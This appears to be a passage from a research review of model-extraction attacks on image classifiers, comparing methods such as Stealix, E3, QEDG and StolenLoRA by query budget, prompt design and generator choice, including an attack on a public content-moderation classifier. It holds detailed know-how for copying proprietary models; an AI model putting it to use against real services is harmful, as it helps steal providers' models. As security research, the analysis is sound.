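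Even with soft labels, entropy may be the wrong target. An answer split equally between cat and dog has an entropy of 0.69, while one spread evenly over ten classes has 2.30. A search for high entropy therefore ranks a picture that the victim can't classify at all above one that lies between two classes, even though the first may show nothing related to the victim's task.

### Using the copy's uncertainty

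The attacker can avoid the hard-label problem by looking for images that confuse the copy instead of the victim. The copy's probabilities are always available and cost no queries. Pei and colleagues do this with a generator trained from scratch. Ideally, its images fall where the copy and the victim disagree, because an answer that the copy already predicts correctly teaches it little. The attacker can't know where they disagree before querying, so the generator aims for the copy's class boundaries. It does this by lowering the variance of the copy's probabilities:

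$$L_{\text{unc}}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(A_k(x)-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

For three classes, this is 0.22 when the copy assigns all the probability to one class, 0.06 when it splits the probability evenly between two, and 0 when all three are equally likely. Like entropy, it pulls the images towards the point where all the classes meet. A second loss therefore pushes images of the same class apart, so that they spread along the boundaries.

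In tests on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 hard-label queries, the copy reached 23.1% accuracy with the uncertainty loss alone, 40.8% with the diversity loss alone, and 38.8% with both. Adding the uncertainty loss thus made the result slightly worse, and it helped only after Pei and colleagues also added flipped and rotated versions of images on which the copy and the victim agreed. These versions keep the victim's original label and require no extra queries. With them, accuracy was 41.9% without the uncertainty loss and 43.8% with it.

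These images have no recognisable content, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, so uncertainty might be more useful for choosing among realistic pictures. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested this on three CIFAR-10 victims that returned hard labels, using pictures from Stable Diffusion. They first trained a copy on a random selection. In each later round, they found the pictures closest to the copy's class boundaries, kept a varied half of them, queried the victim with those, and retrained the copy.

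With 10,000 queries, choosing pictures this way raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points over random selection, depending on the victim. With 20,000, the gain was 1.3 to 4.5 points. With 1,000 or 5,000, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.3. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a copy trained on so few answers isn't yet good enough to identify useful pictures. Searching for pictures that the victim classifies with uncertainty would avoid this weakness, but only when the service returns soft labels.

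### Choosing photographs by class name

Zhu and colleagues argue that attackers don't need to generate images at all, because public photographs already contain the shapes and textures that a copy has to learn. To see how E3 weights the ImageNet categories, write $E$ for MobileCLIP's text encoder, $o_i$ for the name of an ImageNet category and $c_j$ for the name of a victim class. Each category gets a sum of cosine similarities, which E3 then rescales to a weight between 0 and 1:

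$$s_i=\sum_j\cos\big(E(o_i),E(c_j)\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s}$$

The probability of choosing a photograph from category $i$ is $w_i$ times the number of queries divided by the size of the pool. Suppose the victim recognises cats, dogs and trucks, and the pool has three categories of 1,000 photographs each. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Pool category | Cat | Dog | Truck | Sum | Weight |
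|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Minivan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Coral reef | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a budget of 300 queries, the basic probability is 300/3,000, or 10%. The formula selects about 100 photographs of tabby cats, 60 of minivans and none of coral reefs. These total only about 160, so the attacker has to scale them up to about 188 cats and 112 minivans to use the whole budget.

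The example also shows a drawback of adding up the similarities. The minivan is the only good match for trucks, but it gets a lower weight because the victim has two animal classes and one vehicle class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so the sum probably favours animals there too.

Choosing the photographs takes very little time, since the attacker encodes about a thousand short names and doesn't query the victim to make the selection. Generating 100,000 images would take far longer, about 66 hours at the speed Zhuang and colleagues report for a fixed prompt.

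With 100,000 soft-label queries, E3's copy of a 95.0% accurate CIFAR-10 victim reached 94.4% accuracy, and its copy of a 77.3% accurate CIFAR-100 victim reached 72.3%. Marich, an attack that repeatedly selects the most informative images from a public collection, reached 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% on CIFAR-100 with the same number of queries. However, 100,000 is a large number of queries, twice the number of images in either victim's training set.

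### Where E3's accuracy comes from

Comparing class names contributed little to E3's accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues drew photographs from ImageNet at random instead, accuracy fell by 0.37 points, to about 94.0%. The variation between runs was 0.26 points. Random ImageNet photographs with E3's training method would still have beaten Marich by more than three points.

The training method made a much larger difference. Zhu and colleagues also tested E3 and Knockoff Nets when both queried the victim with 50,000 images of the kind it was built for. Knockoff Nets reached 91.6%, and E3 reached 95.5%. E3 first trains the copy on smaller, randomly cropped images, which saves time and makes the training data harder to memorise. But on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet photographs, this step lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%.

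E3 also makes better use of soft labels through temperature scaling, a standard technique in knowledge distillation. It replaces each of the victim's probabilities $p_k$ with

$$\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

and softens the copy's probabilities in the same way. With a temperature $\tau$ of 10, probabilities of 0.989, 0.010 and 0.001 become about 0.47, 0.30 and 0.24. The copy then has to learn which of the unlikely classes the victim considers less unlikely. Earlier attacks had not used the technique because it normally starts from the victim's raw scores. Zhu and colleagues showed that the probabilities are enough, for much the same reason that DFME can recover raw scores from them. But temperature scaling can't recover anything from a hard label, since zero stays zero at any temperature.

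The rest of the accuracy probably comes from ImageNet. Its photographs overlap heavily with CIFAR-10, although Zhu and colleagues treat them as unrelated to the victim's task. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, dozens of birds, several frogs, and many kinds of ship, truck and car. A random sample of 100,000 photographs contains about 100 per category, including more than 10,000 of dogs. Comparing class names can add little when random sampling already finds many suitable images.

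Class names should matter more with a small budget or a specialised victim. With 1,000 queries, random sampling would pick about one photograph from each ImageNet category, and most would be irrelevant. Zhu and colleagues tested neither situation. They found that ImageNet worked 1.22 points better than CIFAR-100 as a source of photographs, but part of this difference may come from the size of the pool, because CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images, fewer than the query budget.

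### Why the published scores can't rank the attacks

E3's 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with the 49.6% that Zhuang and colleagues report for *Stealix*, because E3 had far more to work with. E3 used 100,000 queries with soft labels and could choose from over a million photographs, while *Stealix* used 5,000 queries with hard labels and had one real image per class. The headline results of *DiMEx* use a different budget again, 2,000 queries, and measure agreement instead of accuracy.

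Differences in training can also outweigh the choice of images. Zhuang and colleagues gave one copy 500 of the victim's own training images per class, and it reached only 76.7%. Under those conditions, no choice of images is likely to come close to 94.4%. When Oliynyk and colleagues used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same two network types and hard labels, their copy reached 89.1%. They started it from ImageNet weights and tuned its training, whereas Zhuang and colleagues kept the victim's training settings. The two copies differed by about 12 points even though both learned from CIFAR-10 images.

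### Real and generated images under one budget

Oliynyk and colleagues made a fairer comparison by copying the same victims with three sources of images, keeping the query budget, the hard labels and the type of copy the same. The sources were CIFAR-10 itself, which is the best case for an attacker; CINIC-10, a collection of photographs in the same ten classes, taken mostly from ImageNet; and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-34 victim with 93.6% accuracy.

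| Total queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3 | 71.3 | 66.1 |
| 5,000 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| 20,000 | 93.4 | 87.3 | 76.3 |
| 45,000 | 95.3 | 89.4 | 77.1 |

Photographs beat generated images at every budget, by 5 points at 1,000 queries and by 11 to 13 points at the larger budgets. Even 5,000 photographs were more useful than 45,000 generated images. Photographs also did better at every budget on the two other victims.

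The victim assigned 91.4% of a held-out set of generated images to the intended class, so their prompt consistency was high. The problem seems to be that the images were too easy. Copies trained on them scored about 95% on other generated images but only 66% to 77% on CIFAR-10's test photographs. In contrast, copies trained on CINIC-10 scored lower on other CINIC-10 photographs than on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker's images should be at least as varied and difficult as the victim's. They also point out that easy images make an attacker overestimate how good the copy is.

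This test probably favours photographs somewhat. CINIC-10 as published includes all of CIFAR-10's images, which make up 22% of it, and any left in the attacker's pool would have helped. The generated images also came from a simple method that Oliynyk and colleagues did not try to optimise. Shi and colleagues reached 87.9% with generated images, though they queried the victim with all 200,000 of them. The results therefore show that photographs of the right classes beat simple generated images, but not that they would beat learned prompts or a latent search.

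Photographs of the wrong classes don't have the same advantage. Zhuang and colleagues sent CIFAR-10 images to three victims trained on other data, with 500 hard-label queries per class, and compared the resulting copies with copies trained on images generated from the prompt "a photo of a {class name}".

| Victim's images | CIFAR-10 photographs | Fixed class-name prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 40.1% | 51.2% |
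| PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes) | 22.3% | 24.0% |
| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and paintings) | 39.3% | 31.9% |

On DomainNet, the unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs also beat the other two prompt-based attacks in the comparison, ASPKD and DA-Fusion, and only *Stealix* did better. The prompt specifies photographs, so its images lack DomainNet's sketches and paintings, but this can't explain the prompt's lower score because CIFAR-10 has none either. CIFAR-10's images may be more varied than those from a single prompt.

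An attacker with a few images of the kind the victim classifies can also blend them into a large unrelated collection, as Leao does in a thesis on copying image models. One image per class was enough to beat the methods used for comparison. With ten samples, average performance rose from 85.5% to 92.8%. *Stealix* also needs one real image per class, so the same attacker could use either method, but blending requires no image generator. For object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them, Leao used only generated images and chose which to keep based on the victim's answers. The copy recovered more than 83% of the victim's performance.

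## What feedback and diversity gain under a fixed query budget

Zhuang and colleagues compared learned prompts with fixed ones at the same number of queries, and the learned prompts produced a more accurate copy of every victim. The reason for the gain is less clear, because *Stealix* both uses the victim's answers and sends more varied images than a single-prompt attack.

### The main results

The victims were ResNet-34 networks and the copies were smaller ResNet-18 networks. Each attack had 500 queries per class and received only hard labels. The image-generating attacks in the table below all used Stable Diffusion 2, and every copy trained for 50 epochs with the victim's training settings. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

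The fixed prompt, "a photo of a {class name}", comes from Real Guidance, a method for making extra training images. Real Guidance normally starts from a real image, but Zhuang and colleagues added so much noise that the image had almost no influence. ASPKD used the same prompt to generate 5,000 images per class, queried the victim with 500 of them and estimated labels for the rest. DA-Fusion learned one new word per class from the seed image. The table also includes copies trained on the victim's own images and a reduced version of *Stealix* that runs the PEZ prompt search on the seed image alone.

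| Copy trained on | EuroSAT | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Guidance images | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| ASPKD images | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| DA-Fusion images | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| PEZ images (seed only) | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| *Stealix* images | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| The victim's own images | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
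| (Accuracy of the victim itself) | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

*Stealix* beat the best of the three rival attacks by 7 points on the EuroSAT victim and by 14 to 22 points on the others. Its copies were still far less accurate than the victims, and the CIFAR-10 copy was right about half of the time.

On PASCAL, *Stealix* even beat training on the victim's own images, but it sent 10,000 queries, while PASCAL has only 1,464 training images, about 73 per class. The victim did much better with the same 1,464 images because it started from ImageNet weights.

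The size of the lead also depends on the copy's architecture. On EuroSAT, *Stealix* led DA-Fusion by 14.6 points when the copy was a ResNet-34, but only 3.3 points when it was a MobileNet, a network designed for phones. *Stealix* stayed ahead with all four architectures Zhuang and colleagues tried.

### What the reduced version removes

The PEZ results split *Stealix*'s lead over Real Guidance into two gains. The first comes from replacing the class-name prompt with one learned from the seed image without feedback. The second comes from everything *Stealix* adds to PEZ.

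| Gain in percentage points | EuroSAT | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Real Guidance to PEZ | 8.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| From PEZ to *Stealix* | 5.8 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 9.2 |

On EuroSAT, most of the improvement came before the victim's answers had any effect on the prompts. The attacker evidently learned more from one real satellite image than from the class name. On PASCAL, the seed image alone helped little, probably because many of the dataset's photographs show several objects and PEZ can't isolate the one that defines the class.

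The gain from PEZ to *Stealix* reflects both feedback and greater diversity. PEZ describes the same seed image every time. *Stealix* also uses images that the victim accepted or rejected, so its prompts describe a changing set of images. Removing these images would remove both the feedback and much of the diversity.

Two further experiments, which Zhuang and colleagues do not report, could separate the effects of feedback and diversity. An attacker could use feedback to find the best prompt for each class and then use only that prompt for the remaining queries, which would remove the diversity but keep the feedback. Or the attacker could add randomly chosen generated images to the search without looking at the victim classifier's answers, which would remove the feedback but keep much of the diversity.

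### How much of the victim's data the images cover

Indirect evidence suggests that variety matters. On CIFAR-10, PASCAL and DomainNet, the victim model assigned the intended class to Real Guidance's images about as often as to those from *Stealix*. Copies trained on Real Guidance's images were still 16 to 22 points less accurate, so prompt consistency can't explain the difference.

Zhuang and colleagues measured variety by recall, the share of the victim's real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. They represented the images as feature vectors, drew a sphere around each generated image that reached one of its nearest generated neighbours, and counted the real images inside at least one sphere.

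| Victim's images | Recall of *Stealix* | Recall of DA-Fusion | Recall of Real Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| PASCAL | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DomainNet | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

On EuroSAT, PASCAL and DomainNet, the three attacks rank in the same order by recall as by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Real Guidance and DA-Fusion swap places, and their accuracies differ by less than a point.

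Recall can overstate how well a scattered set of generated images covers the real ones, though. Suppose each image had a single feature, with real images at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Three generated images at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 have tiny spheres and cover only the real image at 5, for a recall of 0.2. Three generated images at 1, 5 and 9 have spheres of radius 4 and cover all five real images, for a recall of 1.0, even though none was generated near 3 or 7. The unsuccessful prompts that *Stealix* tries produce some odd images, which could raise its recall without improving the copy much.

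### Why consistency without variety wastes queries

If the victim model assigns the intended class to 99% of the 500 images generated from a prompt, the attacker could have labelled 495 of them correctly from the prompt alone, without querying the victim. The images may still be useful for training the copy.

If the images are also alike, even the images add little. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. When $n$ measurements have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

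$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent measurements. If 500 images from one prompt had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 10 independent images. Now suppose the attacker uses 50 prompts with 10 images each, and that the correlation is 0.1 within a prompt but 0.02 between prompts. The same 500 queries would then be worth about 43 independent images. These correlations are invented, and the formula applies to averages, while a classifier has to learn more than the average look of a class. But it shows why a small amount of repetition can use up most of a budget.

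ASPKD's results fit this explanation. It trained on up to ten times as many images as Real Guidance, all from the same prompt, and gained 1.7 points on PASCAL but lost 0.3 to 12 points on the other victims. Errors in its estimated labels may also have contributed.

We can learn little about variety from the evidence for prompt consistency. Its correlation with feature distance ranged from −0.63 on EuroSAT to −0.88 on DomainNet, but that distance is measured between the average feature vectors of the generated and real images. A prompt that produced 500 identical images would get a distance of zero if their features matched the real average. The correlations may also be less certain than they appear. Zhuang and colleagues collected 150 scores per class, which would give at least 1,500 data points per victim, but their p-values correspond to only about 25 to 80 data points. They may have averaged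 prompts with similar scores first, which tends to make a correlation look stronger.

The *Stealix* comparison of high- and lower-scoring prompts has a similar limit. The high-scoring prompts led to better copies, but each set of images for a class came from a single prompt, so the test doesn't show whether one excellent prompt is better than fifty fairly good ones. The test also excluded the rejected images, which *Stealix* would normally use for training.

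### Covering all the classes

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, argue that variety is the main thing an attack needs. They measure it by averaging the victim's probabilities over all the query images and taking the entropy of the result:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar V_k\log \bar V_k,\qquad \bar V_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_k(x_i)$$

This entropy is high when the answers cover all the classes evenly. Ten images that the victim confidently assigns to ten different classes score 2.30, the maximum for ten classes, even though each answer has zero entropy. *DiMEx* instead looks for high entropy in the answer to a single image.

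The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy.

| Query images | Entropy of the average answer | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Generator trained for label diversity | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Realistic photographs of faces were less useful than random noise. Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to make the copy's average prediction as even as possible across classes. Its images looked nothing like CIFAR-10 but worked almost as well as CIFAR-100 photographs. The generator used 20 million queries with soft labels. DFME, whose generator is instead trained to produce images on which the copy and victim disagree, reached 86.9% with the same number of queries.

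DFME's images had fairly low entropy, so Liu and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is not the only factor. Difficult images can also produce a good copy.

Label diversity is too easy to achieve for attacks that use prompts. An attacker who generates 500 images for each class name gets a nearly even spread of labels as long as the victim assigns most images to the intended class. On CIFAR-10, Real Guidance must therefore have come close to the maximum label entropy, yet its copy reached only 27.4%. Its images covered all the classes but varied too little within each one, a problem that can be detected with recall but not with label entropy.

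*CaBaGe* tests both kinds of variety with generators trained from scratch. It adds three components to an earlier attack, one at a time, and measures the effect on 13 combinations of dataset and victim network. The attacks use hard labels and between 25,000 and 250,000 queries.

- Training repeatedly on stored images, with equal numbers from each class and a preference for keeping difficult ones, improved accuracy in 8 of the 13 cases. For one small network trained on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 11.4%, barely better than guessing, to 48.6%.
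- Replacing one generator with eight improved accuracy in 10 cases. The eight generators shared the same batch of images, so this needed no extra queries.
- Choosing query images that were balanced across the classes and on which two copies disagreed improved accuracy in 7 cases and reduced it in 6, including both CIFAR-10 victims.

Many of these changes are within the variation between runs. Still, using several generators helped more reliably than choosing difficult images.

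### Images near the decision boundary

Pei and colleagues' QEDG (Query Efficient Data Generation) attack trains a generator to produce queries near the copy's class boundaries. It used its queries more efficiently than earlier generators trained from scratch. With 30,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, its copy reached 43.9% accuracy, compared with 39.5% for the best rival, which used 50,000. On MNIST, it reached 80.2% with 5,000 queries, compared with 64.4% for the same rival with 20,000. Against a digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure service, QEDG needed 20,000 queries to match the rival's result with 100,000.

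Most of the benefit came from the diversity loss, which pushes images of the same class apart. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, adding it raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points, while adding the boundary loss changed accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction. Although one image near a boundary may be informative, many more near the same part of it probably add little information.

*Stealix* reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, a sixth as many as QEDG used. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using a pre-trained image generator helps more than targeting queries precisely. *Stealix* also produces some images near the boundaries, although it doesn't target them. When a prompt for one class produces an image that the victim assigns to another, the image may well contain features of both, and the copy trains on it.

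### The cost in computing time

On EuroSAT, *Stealix* took 6.3 hours, three more than Real Guidance, and scored 14.7 points higher. Zhuang and colleagues ran the other attacks on the same V100 graphics card, where Knockoff Nets took half an hour, DA-Fusion 5.4 hours and ASPKD 28.6 hours.

Those hours may cost as much as the queries. If a graphics card rents for three dollars an hour, three hours cost nine dollars. At the prices given in *Knockoff Nets*, nine dollars would buy 4,500 to 9,000 more queries, roughly doubling or tripling the budget of 5,000. An attacker who worries only about money might prefer the extra queries, although more images from the same fixed prompt might add little. The search is more attractive if a large number of queries would alert the provider to the attack.

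### How fair the comparison is

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They argue that two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if both attackers know the same things. They sort attacks by the images available to the attacker, the detail of the victim's answers, and whether the copy has the same architecture as the victim. This gives 24 combinations, none of which has more than 11 papers.

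Their categories don't include class names, which are central here. Real Guidance and ASPKD are given the names, while *Stealix* is given a real image of each class and no names. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they compare attacks designed for different attackers, and they treat class names as an advantage for the competing methods. But putting the names into one short template makes weak use of that advantage. An attacker with both the names and a real image could combine them, for instance by starting the prompt search from the class name instead of random tokens.

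Reported query counts can also be unreliable. *CaBaGe* reports that the published code for IDEAL sends the victim several altered versions of each image, while IDEAL's paper counts them as one query. On CIFAR data, the real number is 162 times the stated one. If Zhu and colleagues ran this code unchanged, their IDEAL attack sent about 40 million queries, not the reported 250,000. When queries were counted correctly and the victim returned hard labels, IDEAL's copy of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 20.4%.

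A more serious problem for the *Stealix* comparison is that its fixed-prompt baseline, Real Guidance, is weak. Shi and colleagues also used "a photo of a {class}", 500 hard-label queries per class and a ResNet-18 copy on CIFAR-10. When they trained only on the victim's answers, their copy reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for Real Guidance and 49.6% for *Stealix*. The victims, image generation and training settings differed, so these results don't show that a fixed prompt is nearly as good as *Stealix*, which might also have improved with better training. But these differences can evidently change accuracy by about 20 points, roughly the whole lead of *Stealix* over Real Guidance on CIFAR-10.

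### The missing test with varied class-name prompts

The most useful missing baseline is an attack that uses fifty different prompts for each class name, generates ten images from each prompt, and never changes the prompts based on the victim model's outputs. It would use the same number of prompts and queries as *Stealix*. If it did about as well, the advantage of *Stealix* would come mainly from variety, which an attacker who knows the class names can get more easily.

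*StolenLoRA* comes closest to this test. Its language model, GPT-4o mini, varies the subject, background, angle or pose, lighting and style in the prompts for each class name. The paper measures how much accuracy the attack loses without the language model. It also tests a version that queries the victim only when the copy is unsure about an image or disagrees with its class name, and otherwise uses the class name as the training label. The victims recognised 200 bird species or 67 kinds of indoor scene, and each attack had 10,000 queries in total with soft labels. Both victim and copy were large pre-trained networks with a small set of added weights.

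| Victim's task and copy's starting point | No language model | Varied prompts | Varied prompts and chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, same pre-trained network as the victim | 70.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Birds, different pre-trained network | 39.2% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Indoor scenes, same network | 74.7% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Indoor scenes, different network | 47.1% | 59.2% | 65.1% |

Varying the prompts raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points without feedback from the victim. Choosing the queries changed accuracy by −2 to +6 points, and clearly helped only when the copy started from a different network. With varied prompts, using a stronger language model, GPT-4o, added another 1 to 4 points.

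These gains can't be subtracted from the lead of *Stealix*, because pre-trained copies have already learned a lot about images and so benefit less from varied ones. *StolenLoRA* also uses the copy's predictions to choose images, not to improve prompts. Even so, its results make it likely that varied class-name prompts would have beaten the single template in the *Stealix* experiments.

The effect of varied prompts would probably differ between victims. On CIFAR-10, the class names already produce images that the victim accepts, so varied prompts could close much of the gap. On DomainNet, an attacker who knew that the victim also classifies sketches and paintings could ask for them in the prompt. Varying the style in the prompt helped Chen and colleagues a great deal on a similar mix of styles, though they were distilling CLIP rather than attacking a separate victim. On EuroSAT, many different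 descriptions of a forest would help little unless some specified a view from above.

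## When class names or generators do not fit the victim's images

A class-name prompt can fail because the name doesn't describe the victim's images or because the generator can't produce them. Satellite photographs mostly illustrate the naming problem. Stable Diffusion can generate views of land from above, but the prompt "forest" doesn't specify that view. Better wording doesn't help with microscope images of tissue, because the generator hasn't learned to produce them.

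### Names that leave out the view from above

*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) uses the term "visual domain shift" for generated images that show the right object in the wrong visual style. It distinguishes this from semantic errors, where the images show the wrong object because the name has several meanings.

Zhuang and colleagues used EuroSAT to compare several ways of describing such images. The table gives the copy's accuracy after 500 queries per class.

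| Source of the prompts | Information used | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a {class name}" | class name | 51.2% |
| InstructBLIP | class name and seed image | 55.2% |
| DA-Fusion | seed image | 59.0% |
| PEZ | seed image | 60.1% |
| *Stealix* | seed image and victim's answers | 65.9% |

InstructBLIP, the stand-in for a human prompt writer, wrote prompts with phrases such as "aerial view" and "satellite view", but these gained only 4 points over the plain template. The victim rejected most of the resulting images, including over 90% of those for "Residential".

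Scale may explain part of this. Each pixel in a EuroSAT image covers about ten metres of ground, so a house takes up roughly one pixel. The prompt "an aerial view of a residential area" doesn't specify a distance, and a generator will probably respond by drawing roofs and gardens as they look from a low-flying aircraft.

PEZ had less information than InstructBLIP and didn't use the victim's answers either, yet its copy was 5 points more accurate, so the lack of feedback can't be the only reason for InstructBLIP's poor result. PEZ searches directly for tokens that match the seed image, which may capture details that a short English sentence leaves out.

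*Stealix* used the same generator and the victim accepted most of its "Residential" images, so the wording was the main obstacle there. However, the victim can accept images that look nothing like satellite photographs. Zhuang and colleagues report that DA-Fusion turned blurred EuroSAT seeds into random blocks of colour. The copy trained on these images still beat the one trained on InstructBLIP's images, perhaps because colour and texture are good clues to land use at this resolution.

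For some class names, specifying the viewpoint in the prompt isn't enough. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google, on EuroSAT. The model couldn't distinguish "Annual Crop" from "Permanent Crop" without information about what each looks like. Adding "satellite image" to the prompt wouldn't help, because both classes show farmland from above. A longer description might help. In *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025), detailed prompts from a language model significantly improved results on EuroSAT.

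A real image can also supply details that the class name leaves out. *Augmented Conditioning* recommends giving the generator a real image of the class along with its name, which reduced both kinds of mismatch. An attacker with a seed image could do this too. Zhuang and colleagues' version of Real Guidance removed nearly all trace of the seed image, so the 51.2% in the table doesn't show how well conditioning on one would work.

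### A content-moderation classifier

Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a popular public classifier, trained on private data, that sorts pictures into "safe" and "not safe for work". Neither class name describes anything visible, and the fixed prompt failed to produce unsafe pictures. The resulting copy scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. DA-Fusion reached 62.3% and *Stealix* 73.0%, each with one real image and 500 queries per class. All three used the same generator, so the prompt must account for much of the difference.

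Zhuang and colleagues say the copy, which scored 73.0%, effectively replicates the victim. That is generous, because the victim scored 92.0% and the copy covered just over half of the distance between guessing and the victim. The test set contains only 200 images, so the copy's score has a standard error of about 3 points. The lead over the class-name prompt is too large to be luck, but the size of the lead over DA-Fusion is uncertain.

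### Medical images that the generator can't draw

The results were much weaker on two medical victims. PatchCamelyon contains microscope images of lymph node tissue, labelled "benign tissue" or "tumor tissue". RetinaMNIST contains photographs of retinas in five grades of diabetic eye disease, which the attacker sees as "diabetic retinopathy 0" to "diabetic retinopathy 4". These names are also poor descriptions, since a number does not describe how a retina looks.

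| Copy trained on | PatchCamelyon | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME images | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| ASPKD images | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| Real Guidance images | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| DA-Fusion images | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| *Stealix* images | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| The victim's own images | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| (Accuracy of the victim itself) | 91.2% | 61.7% |

On PatchCamelyon, *Stealix* beat the fixed prompt by only 0.4 points, whereas it beat the best rival by 7 to 22 points in the main experiments. A real seed image and the victim's answers hardly helped. A copy trained on the victim's own images was 15 points less accurate than the victim, and using generated images lowered accuracy by another 14 points.

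These results alone don't prove that the generator was at fault. *Stealix* finds its prompts with CLIP, which Radford and colleagues had found weak on lymph node tumours, so the search might have missed a prompt that would have worked. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology*. They gave several generators a real tissue image and asked for variations. Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later version than the one in the attack, produced smooth purple gradients with no recognisable tissue. A poorly worded prompt can't explain that, because the generator had a real image to work from.

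Xiang and colleagues also found that an ordinary CLIP model is poor at matching tissue images with captions. The right caption was among its top ten for only 6.1% of the images in one collection, and for 15.9% after they trained it further on 100,000 generated image-caption pairs. In this field, an attack like *Stealix* therefore has both a weak image generator and a weak model for finding prompts.

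### Accuracy when one class dominates

On RetinaMNIST, a copy can evidently come close to the victim's accuracy while learning very little about retinas. The copy reached 58.0%, which is 94% of the victim's accuracy, but querying the victim with CIFAR-10 images of subjects such as frogs and trucks produced a copy with 56.1% accuracy, the same as the class-name prompt.

Collections of retinal photographs usually contain far more healthy eyes than severely diseased ones. Of the 3,662 images in the APTOS 2019 collection, described in *Addressing High Class Imbalance in Multi-Class Diabetic Retinopathy Severity Grading* (2025), 1,805 show healthy eyes and only 193 belong to the rarest grade. A model that labels every eye healthy is right on 49.3% of these images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five grades, is 20%, because it scores 100% on the healthy grade and 0%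 on the other four.

Networks do learn this shortcut. In *Deep Learning on Retina Images as Screening Tool for Diagnostic Decision Support* (2018), healthy eyes made up 74% of the data, and a network trained without correcting for the imbalance reached 74% accuracy by labelling every image healthy. RetinaMNIST is also unbalanced, and Zhuang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the copy can recognise severe disease.

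The victim's low accuracy adds to the uncertainty. If the victim is right on 61.7% of the test images and the copy on 58.0%, both must be right on at least 19.7% of them, but they could disagree on all the rest. The true agreement is surely higher, but it can't be calculated from the two accuracies. For a weak victim with unbalanced classes, agreement within each class would be a much more informative measure of the copy.

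### Generators made for specialised images

An attacker could use a generator built for satellite images instead of a general-purpose one. The survey *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) lists several based on Stable Diffusion, including the publicly available RS-SD, DiffusionSat and GeoSynth. DiffusionSat accepts a text prompt and details such as location, cloud cover and the ground distance each pixel covers. An attacker could therefore set the scale directly, which might solve the problem with "Residential". Radar images are harder. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes radar generators as still at an early stage and favours adapting generators already trained on optical images.

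Xiang and colleagues trained a tissue image generator called MUPAD on 100 million image patches and 1.6 million text-image pairs. On a measure of how well images matched their prompts, MUPAD scored 0.53, an earlier tissue generator called PathLDM scored 0.41, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.02. FLUX.2, a newer general-purpose generator, scored 0.39, though one of its images was a repetitive grid of cells. MUPAD would be an obvious choice for attacking a classifier like one trained on PatchCamelyon.

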